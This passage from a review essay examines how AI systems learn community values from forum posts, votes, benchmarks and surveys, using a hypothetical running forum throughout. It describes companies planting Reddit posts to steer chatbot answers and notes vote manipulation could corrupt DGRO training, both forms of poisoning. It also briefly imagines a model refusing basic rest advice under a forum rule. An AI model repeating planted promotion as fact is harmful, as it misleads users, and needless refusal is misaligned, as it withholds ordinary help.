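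DGRO assumes, as Gerard and Volkova state openly, that the replies a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to be the ones it prefers. In their notation, the reply with the highest density also has the highest expected preference. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. On the running forum, for example, the densest region around a question about a sore shin is full of boasts.

Gerard and Volkova tested the assumption on pairs from seven subreddits in the Stanford dataset, where votes were available. The reply that members had voted higher also had the higher density in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit, compared with 50% for guessing. A supervised model trained on human preference labels picked the higher-voted reply in 65% to 80% of pairs. Density did almost as well as the supervised model on r/AskHistorians, at 72% against 74%, but trailed it by 15 points on r/AskCulinary.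 When the researchers measured density against 1,000 random replies from the subreddit instead of restricting the comparison to similar posts, the average across the seven subreddits fell from 64% to 57%.

They also trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on pairs labelled by density. It recovered a substantial part of the accuracy the same model reached when trained on the real votes.

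The pool of earlier replies used in these tests mixed preferred and non-preferred answers, with the labels removed. It therefore held no information about which replies members had liked better, so density could only measure how typical a reply was. The tests show that typical replies tend to get more votes than unusual ones, which is useful to know where votes are missing. But typical replies may get more votes because unusual ones are often off topic or hard to follow, which has little to do with a community's values.

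Gerard and Volkova point out that density became more accurate as members agreed more strongly, which they wouldn't expect from an artifact of the estimator. The correlation was 0.48 across all the subreddits and statistically reliable within four of the seven. This suggests that density tracks something members react to. But the same pattern would appear if density measured only typicality, because a reply that loses by a wide margin is more likely to be bizarre.

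Density also ranks candidates when none of them is good. In one example from an eating disorder community, someone defended buying semaglutide, a weight loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own. A member replied that nobody can guarantee the safety of the mixed version. One machine-written candidate asked whether there really was a shortage, and the other defined the keto diet. The definition ranked higher, and DPO trains on that ranking like any other.

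### Who judged the replies

Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to communities with no labelled preferences to check against: eating disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language communities on the network VK that document a conflict. DGRO's replies beat those of the unadapted model in 72% to 81% of comparisons, and those of a model prompted with examples from the community in 60% to 66%.

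The gain over plain fine-tuning on the same data was much smaller. According to the paper's table, DGRO won between 53.8% and 57.6% of those comparisons. The figure for the eating disorder subreddits is 58.8% in the text but 53.8% in the table. With a margin of error of about three points, the lower figure is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

Three small commercial language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each made these judgments three times. As a check, three domain experts per community judged a sample of 200 examples. The models' combined verdict matched the expert majority 78% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

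Domain experts are not the same as members. The experts and the language models also judged replies only on relevance and authenticity, defined as fit with the community's usual tone, framing and style. Neither was asked whether a reply would help the person who received it.

Some of the replies look helpful. When a member was about to binge, the DGRO model wrote that such moments are hard, praised the member's progress and suggested pausing to breathe, while the fine-tuned model kept repeating that it was sorry. A typical reply in a kind community is likely to be kind, but in the pro-eating-disorder community that Chu and colleagues imitated, the typical reply to the same message could be dangerous.

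Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent, that DGRO reproduces harmful norms and misinformation by design, and that a coordinated group could corrupt it by manipulating votes. They consider it unsuitable for a whole platform. They recommend it for stable communities whose values fit the purpose of the deployment, and say that communities with harmful norms still need explicit human supervision. This advice is sensible, but a developer who follows it has to find out what the community's values are some other way before using the method.

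### What the benchmarks count as valued

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can recognise what a community approves of. In both, the researchers derived the right answers from vote scores.

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses 75,000 comments posted in 15 subreddits in 2016 and early 2017. It labels a comment as valued if its score was in the top 5% for its subreddit and as not valued if it was in the bottom 70%, and leaves out everything in between. This makes the labels cleaner but uses "valued" loosely, since a plain answer that solved one person's problem could easily fall in the bottom 70%. The cut-off is also set for each subreddit rather than each thread, so a comment in a busy thread has a better chance of reaching the top 5%. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that visibility, timing and bandwagon voting all affect scores.

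The researchers measured success mainly by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random valued comment above a random non-valued one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained separately on each subreddit, did best, averaging 0.74. The best result from prompting alone was 0.62, from GPT-4o when the prompt included the comment being replied to and a description of the subreddit. Asking models to reason step by step did not consistently help.

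With the simplest prompts, the models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. GPT-4o often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would get. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

The test may explain part of this failure. The basic prompt asked whether a comment was in the subreddit's top 5%, but half of the test comments were, so a model that took the question literally would have answered "no" far too often. Newer models might also do better. But two language models with only four billion weights reached about 0.70 after fine-tuning, so learning from a community's votes helped.

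Goyal and colleagues also ranked comments by low toxicity alone. This predicted popularity slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.45, so the more toxic comments were, on average, slightly more likely to be popular.

Lin and Wei wanted CommunityBench to measure how a community's approval divides among several replies. Reddit provides only a comment's net score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Lin and Wei estimated each comment's upvotes and downvotes from this score and the share of upvotes on the post above it. They smoothed the estimates, then divided each reply's expected upvotes by the total for all the replies being compared. If two replies had 60 and 20 expected upvotes, the benchmark would record a three-to-one preference for the first.

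A comment's net score can hide disagreement. As Lin and Wei note, a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same net score as one with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes. Their method gives both comments the same estimate if they are under the same post, because it uses only the comment's net score and the post's share of upvotes. A reply that split the community evenly would therefore look the same as one that few people noticed.

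The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, picked the favourite reply 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among an average of four options. These models are now out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to what current ones can do. Accuracy was lower for smaller communities, which have the most to gain from an accurate model.

GPT-4o was much better at recognising communities than at predicting their votes. When choosing which community had produced a set of replies, it was right 84% of the time, and nearly as often without the voting data, so it evidently recognised communities by their subjects and wording. It picked the community's favourite reply only 38.6% of the time.

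The votes themselves may explain part of the shortfall. If luck and timing often decide which comment gets more votes, a long-standing member would often fail to pick the higher-voted reply too. Kumar and colleagues trained a model specifically to predict the winners of their pairs, and it was right only 64% to 66% of the time even when given the subreddit's name. Without testing members on the same tasks, it is hard to tell how much a better model could improve on these results.

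### Reading values out of popular comments

Researchers can also try to explain votes after the fact. In the 16,000 highly upvoted comments that Goyal and colleagues studied, relatability and concision were about as widespread as humour in 2016, each appearing in at least 77 of the 80 subreddits. In 2022, relatability still appeared in almost every subreddit, but concision was no longer among the most widespread qualities.

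GPT-4o received each comment's parent comment and a description of the subreddit, and listed up to three keywords for what had made the comment popular. Two annotators checked 160 of the comments and found that 77% of the keywords fitted. This confirms that a comment was funny, for example, but not that people upvoted it for that reason. GPT-4o labelled only popular comments, and the unpopular ones may also have contained many jokes.

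The evidence on kindness is stronger because the researchers compared comments with high and low scores. They used existing classifiers to rate how supportive, agreeable and polite each comment was. In 2016, kinder comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in 76% of the subreddits with a statistically clear result. In 2022, the figure was 82%. Yet Goyal and colleagues cite a survey in which such prosocial behaviour was the quality Reddit moderators most often wanted to encourage. Moderators may want something that members don't, or members may value kindness without thinking to upvote it.

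Votes can also miss a value that isn't visible in a comment. For example, readers can't tell that a reply supports a newcomer unless they know the other person is new. And members sometimes upvote things that few of them would defend as a value. GPT-4o judged 135 of the popular comments unworthy of an upvote, most often because of offensive or derogatory language.

### When people engage with what they don't want

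Social media feeds give more direct evidence that people's behaviour can differ from their wishes, because researchers can ask users about the posts an algorithm chose for them. Companies commonly rank these feeds by engagement, meaning predicted clicks, likes, replies and time spent.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will put them somewhere else. A host who refills the bowl because it is empty could make things worse, though refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

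Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. The impulsive side moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective side decides whether to visit the platform at all and, when impulse doesn't take over, whether to stay. They assume, without proving it, that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones.

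Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side until it has had enough, and W is the value of doing something else instead. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more, and a probability p that impulse carries the user on regardless. The user's expected net benefit S and number of items viewed T are

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

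In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers the part that continued only on impulse. If S would be negative, the user stays away. In the table's example, v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user would ideally look at ten items.

| Pull of impulse (p) | Items viewed (T) | Net benefit to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
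| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that tracked only the number of items viewed would keep increasing p, and views would rise until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the value of p that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no net benefit.

In this model, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point if the items that appeal to impulse are also worth more on reflection, so high engagement isn't always a bad sign. The platform can't tell from the length of visits whether this is happening, which is an instance of Gabriel's objection that different preferences fit the same behaviour. The platform wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes from misreading them, not from greed.

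An upvote takes a little more thought than scrolling to the next item, so the model may exaggerate the problem for votes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap among real users. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted several kinds of engagement, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

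Overall, users rated the tweets the algorithm chose by predicting their engagement only slightly higher than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

Milli and colleagues then reranked each person's 20 or so tweets by the answers. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. People might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the 20 had included more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and their quick answers about tweets fell short of considered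 judgments.

The kind of engagement matters too. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024. It compared the values people said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values a language model found in posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings of values matched perfectly, and −1 that they were opposite.

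| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People's likes and reposts reflected their stated values to some extent, but their replies hardly did. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people often reply in order to argue, and that X's algorithm, which weights predicted replies heavily, then promotes more posts of the kind they argued with. They haven't tested this explanation directly. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, so the figures for replies are based on little data.

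An upvote resembles a like more than a reply, which is encouraging for methods based on votes. But Gerard and Volkova treated replies as a sign of acceptance on Twitter and on the eating disorder forums. People in a support group probably reply to comfort each other more often than to argue, so the pattern on X may not hold there. A developer would need to check what a reply usually means in each community.

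The posts people choose for themselves can differ greatly from those an engagement ranking would show them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to suit their own preferences, and their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did.

Platforms can combine engagement with users' answers to questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the Twitter audit, describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that using these answers in the ranking can improve user retention. Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies the same result, because in it a user's reflective side decides whether to come back. But users answer such questions far less often than they click, so platforms have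 much less of this evidence to learn from.

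## Who writes the posts, and do they mean what they write?

A model trained on a forum's archive weights members by how much they post, so what it learns about the community depends on who posts. It also depends on whether they believe what they write. Either problem can occur without the other, since members who all post equally often could still be joking or bluffing, and honest posters could make up only a tenth of the forum's readers.

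### The 90-9-1 rule

The usual rule of thumb about who posts comes from the web usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who wrote in *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality* (2006) that participation "often more or less follows" a pattern in which 90% of users only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% account for most contributions. A longer extract in the blog post *"90-9-1" Rule for User Participation* (2010) credits Will Hill of Bell Communications Research with the first in-depth study of this imbalance, in the early 1990s.

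The rule combines the claim that most members never post with the claim that a few members write most of the posts. The second claim has held up better.

In *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, van Mierlo (2014) tested the rule on support forums for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and quitting smoking. The most active 1% of the 63,990 registered members wrote 73.6% of the posts. The stop-smoking forum supplied most of those posts, but even on the forum where posting was most evenly spread, the top 1% wrote 59%.

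The study is weaker evidence about the number of lurkers. Van Mierlo ranked the members by how much they posted and called the bottom 90% lurkers, although about 6,000 of them had posted at least once. In all, 19.4% of registered members had posted, roughly twice the share the rule predicts. But anyone could read the forums without registering, so the share of all readers who posted must have been lower.

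The share of members who don't post varies widely between communities. Nonnecke and Preece (2000), in *Lurker demographics*, followed 109 email discussion lists for 12 weeks and counted anyone who sent nothing as a lurker. Lurkers made up 46% of the average health support list and 82% of the average software support list, and the figure for individual lists ranged from 0% to 99%. The share also depends on the definition of a lurker, and when Nonnecke and Preece included people who had sent up to three messages, the average for software lists rose above 90%.

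In a small group with a shared problem, most members can take part while a few still write a large share of the content. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group of 774 people, of whom 59.7% had posted or commented. Ten members wrote 42% of the posts and 35% of the comments.

People click more often than they post, but most reading leads to neither. Bagir, Diaz-Diaz and colleagues (*Beyond Active Engagement*, 2023) studied tweets about military aid to Ukraine and found fewer than two likes, replies or shares for every 100 times a tweet appeared on a screen. This figure counts views, not people, so it can't show how many users never react to anything.

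### A forum of 10,000 runners

Suppose the running forum has 10,000 members. A hundred of them post three times a day, 900 post once a month, and 9,000 never post. In a 30-day month the hundred regulars write 9,000 posts and the occasional posters write 900, so 1% of the members write 91% of the posts.

Now suppose 80% of the regulars and 20% of everyone else approve of training through injury, and that every post is about this question and reflects its author's view.

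Approving posts: 0.8 × 9,000 + 0.2 × 900 = 7,380 of 9,900, or about 75%

Approving members: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 9,900 = 2,060 of 10,000, or about 21%

A model that matched the archive perfectly would therefore produce posts defending training through injury three times out of four, although four out of five members oppose it. This mismatch arises even though nobody on the forum has lied or joked.

Unequal posting causes this error only when the heaviest posters think differently from other members, and the size of the error depends on how differently they think. If 20% of the regulars approved, the same share as among other members, then 20% of the posts would be approving, however much the regulars wrote.

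### How heavy posters differ

In South Korea, people who comment more on the news also tend to be ruder. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, collected 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, the country's dominant news site, from 2008 to 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, and this inequality was greatest under political stories. In a sample, a classifier labelled 60% of comments by the most active 1% as uncivil or hateful, compared with 39% of comments by the least active 40%. These figures exclude people who read the news but never commented.

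Reddit shows a similar pattern, though part of it comes from how researchers counted. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, cite an earlier analysis in which 3.1% of active accounts had posted a severely toxic comment within 18 months. Those accounts wrote 33% of all comments on the platform, toxic or not. But one severely toxic comment was enough to put an account in the group, and someone who writes thousands of comments has far more chances to write one. Kim and Noh's comparison avoids this problem because it uses the share of each group's comments that were hostile.

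Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) use this kind of evidence in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* to argue that norms are often more extreme on social media than offline. In an essay quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, Van Bavel adds that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets.

Most of this research concerns politics and news, where anger is a common reason to write. Heavy posters elsewhere may simply know more. Van Mierlo cites a study of the stop-smoking forum in which experienced quitters replied quickly to newcomers' first posts. A model that gave those quitters extra weight would misrepresent the membership, but it might well give better advice than one that counted every member equally.

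### Why lurkers stay silent

Researchers who start from an archive can't study people who wrote nothing, so Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) built their own communities for *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*. They recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit, surveyed them, and randomly assigned them to six private subreddits to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in 2024. Of these participants, 331 wrote a total of 5,819 comments, and weekly surveys recorded the impressions of many who wrote none.

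Participants who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were more likely to stay silent. But among those who commented at least once, people with the same complaints wrote more. Oswald and colleagues suggest that a hostile atmosphere drives away people who mind hostility, leaving those who mind it less or enjoy a fight.

The surveys recorded these impressions while the discussions were going on, so commenting could also have shaped the impressions. Someone who comments forty times gets into more arguments and has more reason to call the place toxic. The discussions were mild, and most participants were liberals who agreed with each other, so the experiment may understate what happens on a hostile forum. It may also have little bearing on forums about films or running.

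Oswald and colleagues also tried to even out participation. Offering participants $2 for each day they posted a serious comment helped somewhat, but reminding them to stay civil made no detectable difference.

Lurkers themselves give more ordinary reasons for not posting. *The top five reasons for lurking* (Preece, Nonnecke and Andrews, 2003) surveyed members of 375 discussion boards on Microsoft's MSN and received responses from 219 people who had never posted. Respondents could choose more than one reason.

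| Reason for not posting | Share of lurkers |
|---|---|
| Reading is enough | 53.9% |
| Still learning about the group | 29.7% |
| Shy about posting | 28.3% |
| Others respond the way I would | 18.7% |
| The messages or the group are low quality | 7.8% |
| Concern about aggressive responses | 5.9% |

Someone who stays quiet because others have already made the point presumably agrees with at least some posters, so silence doesn't always hide dissent. But about 42% of the lurkers said they had got less out of the community than they expected, compared with 16% of posters, and the lurkers had less respect for the people who posted. Only 2.3% of those invited answered the survey, and the lurkers who most disliked a board had probably stopped reading it before the invitation appeared.

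### Jokes, outrage and running with the crowd

So far the runners have meant what they wrote. Real posters also joke, provoke people for fun and play to an audience. More than a fifth of the real comments that Wen and colleagues used were sarcastic, and a program that took those literally could have misread what the writers meant.

Training doesn't separate jokes from beliefs. The post "Shins are a suggestion" has the same effect on a model's weights whether its author runs on injured shins or is making fun of people who do. This hardly matters for imitation, because the model only has to produce the joke at the right moment. But a developer would be wrong to treat the joke as evidence of what runners value, and a newcomer who doesn't know the forum's humour could make the same mistake.

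Some of the best evidence that posts mislead readers about their authors concerns anger. The psychologist William Brady asked Twitter users how outraged they felt when they posted, and had other people judge the same messages. The readers inferred more outrage than the authors reported, and those who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated it more. Authors might play down their anger when a researcher asks, but a model trained on such messages would learn their wording, and its readers would presumably overestimate the outrage too.

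Sincerity is hardest to study on anonymous boards such as /pol/, the one GPT-4chan imitated. Posters have no accounts, so a researcher can't follow one person from thread to thread or compare a post with what its author says elsewhere. A survey would have to rely on volunteers, and people who write outrageous things for fun may answer it in the same spirit. An ethnographer who spends months on the board can learn its running jokes and notice which remarks regulars take seriously, but can't count how many posters privately believe them. Researchers will therefore have much weaker evidence of what these posters believe than of what they write.

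People also misstate their views to avoid trouble, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In his theory, as Oswald and colleagues summarise it, someone deciding what to say in public weighs their material interest in the issue, the effect on their reputation, and their need to express what they really think. One post on a large forum rarely changes anything material, so someone posting there weighs mostly reputation and honesty.

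Suppose a runner privately thinks injured people should rest. Saying so would bring satisfaction worth 2 and ridicule worth −3, for a total of −1. Silence is worth 0. Boasting about running through pain would reduce the runner's self-respect by 1 but earn upvotes worth 2, for a total of 1, so the runner boasts. If the upvotes were worth nothing, the runner would stay silent. The boast falsifies the runner's view, so the archive not only lacks that view, as it would after silence, but also contains the opposite one.

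The Reddit experiment supports part of this story. Participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes went on to comment more. But among people who commented at all, those who felt further from the group's opinions wrote more, apparently because some of them like to argue. The "spiral of silence" theory would predict the opposite, since it holds that people keep quiet when they believe they are in the minority.

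### When members misjudge each other

Members of a community can also misjudge how many others share their view, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. On the running forum, a lurker who opposes training through injury reads an archive in which 75% of posts defend it and concludes that most runners disagree. In fact, 79% of members agree with the lurker. If this mistake keeps people quiet, the archive stays as it is and later readers make the same mistake.

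Lee and colleagues measured a mistake of this sort in three studies of 1,090 Americans. On average, participants guessed that about 43% of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, but the actual figure was 3.1%. They understood the definition. In one study, 185 people sorted sample comments into toxic and non-toxic quite accurately, but all but eight of them overestimated how many accounts had posted such comments.

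The size of the error depends on how strictly "severely toxic" is defined. The 3.1% figure is based on comments that the classifier predicted nine out of ten readers would find severely toxic. With a threshold of five out of ten, the figure rises to 33.1%, and the error shrinks from 38 percentage points to 8. People also tend to overestimate the size of small groups in general, so social media may not be the only cause.

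Participants also underestimated how much other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content. Those who learned how many users were actually toxic were less likely to make this mistake, which suggests that it came partly from overestimating that number. Developers can make the same mistake. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes a paper in which Oswald and others compare political posts to the tip of an iceberg and warn that they mislead researchers as well as users about public opinion.

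### Posts planted by companies

Some posts don't come from members. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that they did so because companies selling these products had been secretly posting on the forum for chatbots to pick up. Marketers call this AI-engine optimization. According to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), the moderators objected to the coordinated promotion, not the subject itself.

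Shopifreaks' *Brands are spamming Reddit's r/biohackers* (2026) describes agencies that use old, human-looking accounts and pay real people to slip brand names into popular threads. These posts are hard to spot and can pass every test of resemblance, because their writers imitate members' posts. They can also earn genuine upvotes from members who don't recognise them as advertising.

The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case as *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026). But that entry and the two marketing sites all rely on press reports of the moderators' account, so they add little independent evidence about how many posts were fake or how much chatbots' answers changed. The trade itself is well documented. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* names RedRover, a company that advertises brand placements on Reddit.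 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes bought accounts and members' complaints about ChatGPT-written stories in a personal advice forum.

The ban also distorts the archive. Genuine members can no longer start threads about peptides, though many of them care about the subject, so a model trained on later posts might treat it as a minor interest.

### What reweighting by author could repair

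A developer can give every poster equal influence in training by dividing each post's weight by the number of posts its author wrote. On the running forum, 80 regulars and 180 occasional posters approve of training through injury, or 26% of the 1,000 posters. That is far closer to the true 21% than the archive's 75%.

Reweighting makes the model depend heavily on people who each wrote one post that month, because their 900 posts now carry 90% of the weight. The model will also score worse as an imitation, because it no longer matches the archive's proportions. A developer who first drops people with few comments, as Ghaffari and colleagues did with anyone who had fewer than ten, has already removed most of the people reweighting was meant to help.

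Reweighting by author can increase the influence of planted posts. Suppose a company runs 50 accounts on the forum and posts once a month from each. Its posts make up 0.5% of the archive, but its accounts make up 4.8% of the posters, so reweighting multiplies its influence nearly tenfold. To prevent this, the developer would need to know which accounts belong to the same owner, which the company hides. Reweighting by author is also impossible on a board without accounts, because the developer can't tell which posts share an author.

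Reweighting doesn't help with sincerity either. It changes how much a joke or an insincere boast counts, but the model still learns it as written.

The largest gap is the 9,000 members who never post. Reweighting worked well in the example only because the lurkers happened to agree with the occasional posters. In the table, the posts stay the same and the lurkers' views change.

| Lurkers who approve of training through injury | All members who approve | Estimate from raw posts | Estimate with posters counted equally |
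|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 74.5% | 26% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 74.5% | 26% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 74.5% | 26% |
| 80% | 74.6% | 74.5% | 26% |
| 100% | 92.6% | 74.5% | 26% |

The same archive could come from a community where almost everyone opposes training through injury or from one where almost everyone approves of it. If the lurkers thought like the regulars, the raw posts would reflect the community's views almost exactly, and reweighting them would make the estimate less accurate.

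Pollsters often make up for people missing from a sample by giving extra weight to respondents of similar age, gender or education, but this may not work for lurkers. Preece and colleagues found no significant differences between lurkers and posters in age, gender, education or employment, but large differences in how they felt about the community. Oswald and colleagues likewise found no demographic trait that reliably predicted who would stay silent. A developer could match the posters to the whole membership on all these traits and still get the lurkers' opinions wrong, so the developer would have to ask the lurkers to learn what they think.

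## What do members say they value when they are asked?

A survey can reach people who read a forum without posting. It can also cover things no single post shows, such as whether the forum has grown too big or whether its moderators listen. Researchers have put such questions to thousands of Reddit users, and to members of communities whose posts look alarming to outsiders.

### Nine values across 2,151 subreddits

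Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2024), in *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, asked 212 members of 627 subreddits to describe in their own words what they valued in those communities, rather than giving them a list of values chosen in advance. The researchers then sorted the 1,481 responses into 29 kinds of value within nine broad categories, including quality of content, trust, diversity and the size of the community.

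In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) based a much larger survey on an earlier version of this list, asking 2,769 people about 2,151 subreddits. To keep the questionnaire manageable, they used only nine values: quality, variety, diversity, trust, engagement, inclusion, size, democracy and safety. For each subreddit, participants rated the current state of each value on an 11-point scale and said whether they wanted the community to focus on it more, less or about the same. They also ranked all nine by importance.

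On average, members ranked quality of content first, and size and democracy (members' input into moderators' decisions) last. Priorities varied a lot with the kind of community. News communities ranked trust 2.62 places higher than meme communities did, and communities for particular groups of people, such as r/teenagers, ranked inclusion 1.21 places higher than picture-sharing ones. Safety, which the survey defined as the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour, ranked in the middle on average, but it was the most important value in 171 communities and the least important in 176.

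Those last two counts are less reliable than they look. Only 404 of the 2,151 subreddits had three or more responses, so a subreddit's top value was often the opinion of one or two people. The researchers calculated that a subreddit's average stabilizes at about 15 responses, and only 122 subreddits had at least ten. The comparisons between kinds of community are more reliable than a claim about any one small subreddit because they pool many answers.

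Weld and colleagues measured disagreement by averaging the distance between each answer and the mean for that subreddit. Answers about the current state of safety were on average 2.67 points from the mean, 47.4% more than the 1.81 points for the other values. Members also disagreed 13.3% more about how important safety was. They disagreed less about whether their community should do more about it.

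The researchers did not ask about past abuse, but they think the low safety ratings probably came from members who had been through something bad. If so, an average is a poor guide to safety. If nine runners rate their forum's safety at 9 and a tenth, whom the regulars have mocked for months, rates it at 0, the average is still 8.1.

People who had joined Reddit within the past year were happier with their communities than those who had been there for at least five years. For example, the newer users rated their communities 0.74 points higher on trustworthiness. Weld and colleagues take this as a sign that subreddits are good at absorbing newcomers. But participants chose which communities to answer about, and newcomers probably wouldn't have chosen a community where they had a bad first week.

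Moderators ranked safety, engagement and diversity higher than other members of the same communities did, and democracy lower. On average, moderators still wanted slightly more democracy. Their average desired change was 0.15, compared with 0.35 for other members, on a scale where 0 apparently means "about right" and 1 means "more". The paper reports this difference as moderators wanting their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members do. Moderators write the rules, usually without a vote, so a developer who takes a forum's rules as its members' stated values is mostly getting the moderators' values.

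Surveys are slow and expensive, so Weld and colleagues tried to predict the answers from public statistics such as a subreddit's age, topic and number of removed posts. This worked well for some questions. Their program could separate communities that cared a great deal about trust from those that cared little, with an AUROC of 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5. But it scored 0.39 for the importance of safety and 0.44 for the current state of safety, no better than guessing. The test used few communities and the program did not read any posts, so a language model might do better. For now, developers can't use these statistics to predict a community's views on safety, the value members disagree about most.

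### Support for rules and support for removals

General questions about safety or quality don't show what members would do about a particular comment. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) asked members of that subreddit both general questions and questions about particular comments. r/ChangeMyView is a debating forum where people post an opinion they accept may be flawed and others argue against it. Posters who change their mind award a point called a delta to the commenter who persuaded them. The persuasion experiment described in *Can AI Change Your View?* later took place on the same forum.

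The study needed private moderation records, so the researchers approached the moderators of 20 subreddits. Only the moderators of r/ChangeMyView agreed to everything the study required. They already publish detailed guidelines and explain most of their removals, so members of other subreddits may agree with their moderators even less.

Koshy and colleagues asked members whether they knew the forum's rules and how moderators applied them, and whether they agreed with both. In spring 2022 they sent the survey to 8,376 people who had commented on the forum, and 798 completed it.

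Each participant first read five real comments and said whether they would remove each one and whether they thought the moderators would. Somebody had reported nearly all of the comments for breaking a rule. Next, participants tried to pick the forum's five rules out of a list of ten. On average, 82% of participants picked each real rule and 30% picked each decoy, but only 13% got the whole list right. Finally, participants rated their support for the real rules from 1 to 5 and reviewed the comments again with the rules in front of them.

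The rules were popular. For four of the five, more than 70% of participants gave a rating of 4 or 5. The table shows each rule's average rating alongside the judgments of the two members who read the same reported comment.

| Rule | Average support (out of 5) | Both members would remove the comment | One would remove it, one would keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replies must challenge the poster's view | 4.5 | 13% | 43% |
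| No rudeness or hostility | 4.1 | 23% | 37% |
| No accusations of bad faith | 3.5 | 10% | 28% |
| Award deltas only for a real change of view | 4.5 | 4% | 15% |
| Comments must contribute something | 4.1 | 15% | 32% |

The problem is clearest with the first rule, which members supported as strongly as any other. Moderators had removed about 80% of the comments reported under it, but the two members who read such a comment both wanted it removed in only 13% of cases. Across the five rules, the correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from about 0.14 to 0.45.

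Members were also bad at predicting what moderators would do. They expected removal in 39% of the cases reported under the first rule, about half the real figure. Their predictions correlated at 0.89 with their own opinions, so they seem to have assumed that moderators thought much as they did. After seeing the rules, members said that a rule applied roughly as often as moderators had removed comments, but they still often picked out different comments.

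Some of this disagreement has little to do with moderators. Members disagreed with each other on 30% of the comments. In a small pilot, four moderators judged 134 old comments and disagreed with the original decision 26% of the time, nearly as often as ordinary members did. The main survey also consisted almost entirely of reported comments, so few were obviously harmless and many were borderline. Some participants may have agreed that a comment was bad but thought removal was too harsh, and a few suggested warnings or locked replies instead. The rule on deltas, where moderators usually warn people first, had the highest correlation.

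Even allowing for all that, the gap on the first rule is too large for hard cases alone to explain. Members can share a principle and still reject much of what moderators do to enforce it. On the running forum, a developer might find overwhelming support for the ban on medical advice and train a model to obey it. The same members could be annoyed when the model refuses to tell a newcomer with a sore shin to rest, because they consider that advice common sense. A survey that included the newcomer's question and a few possible replies would have revealed this objection.

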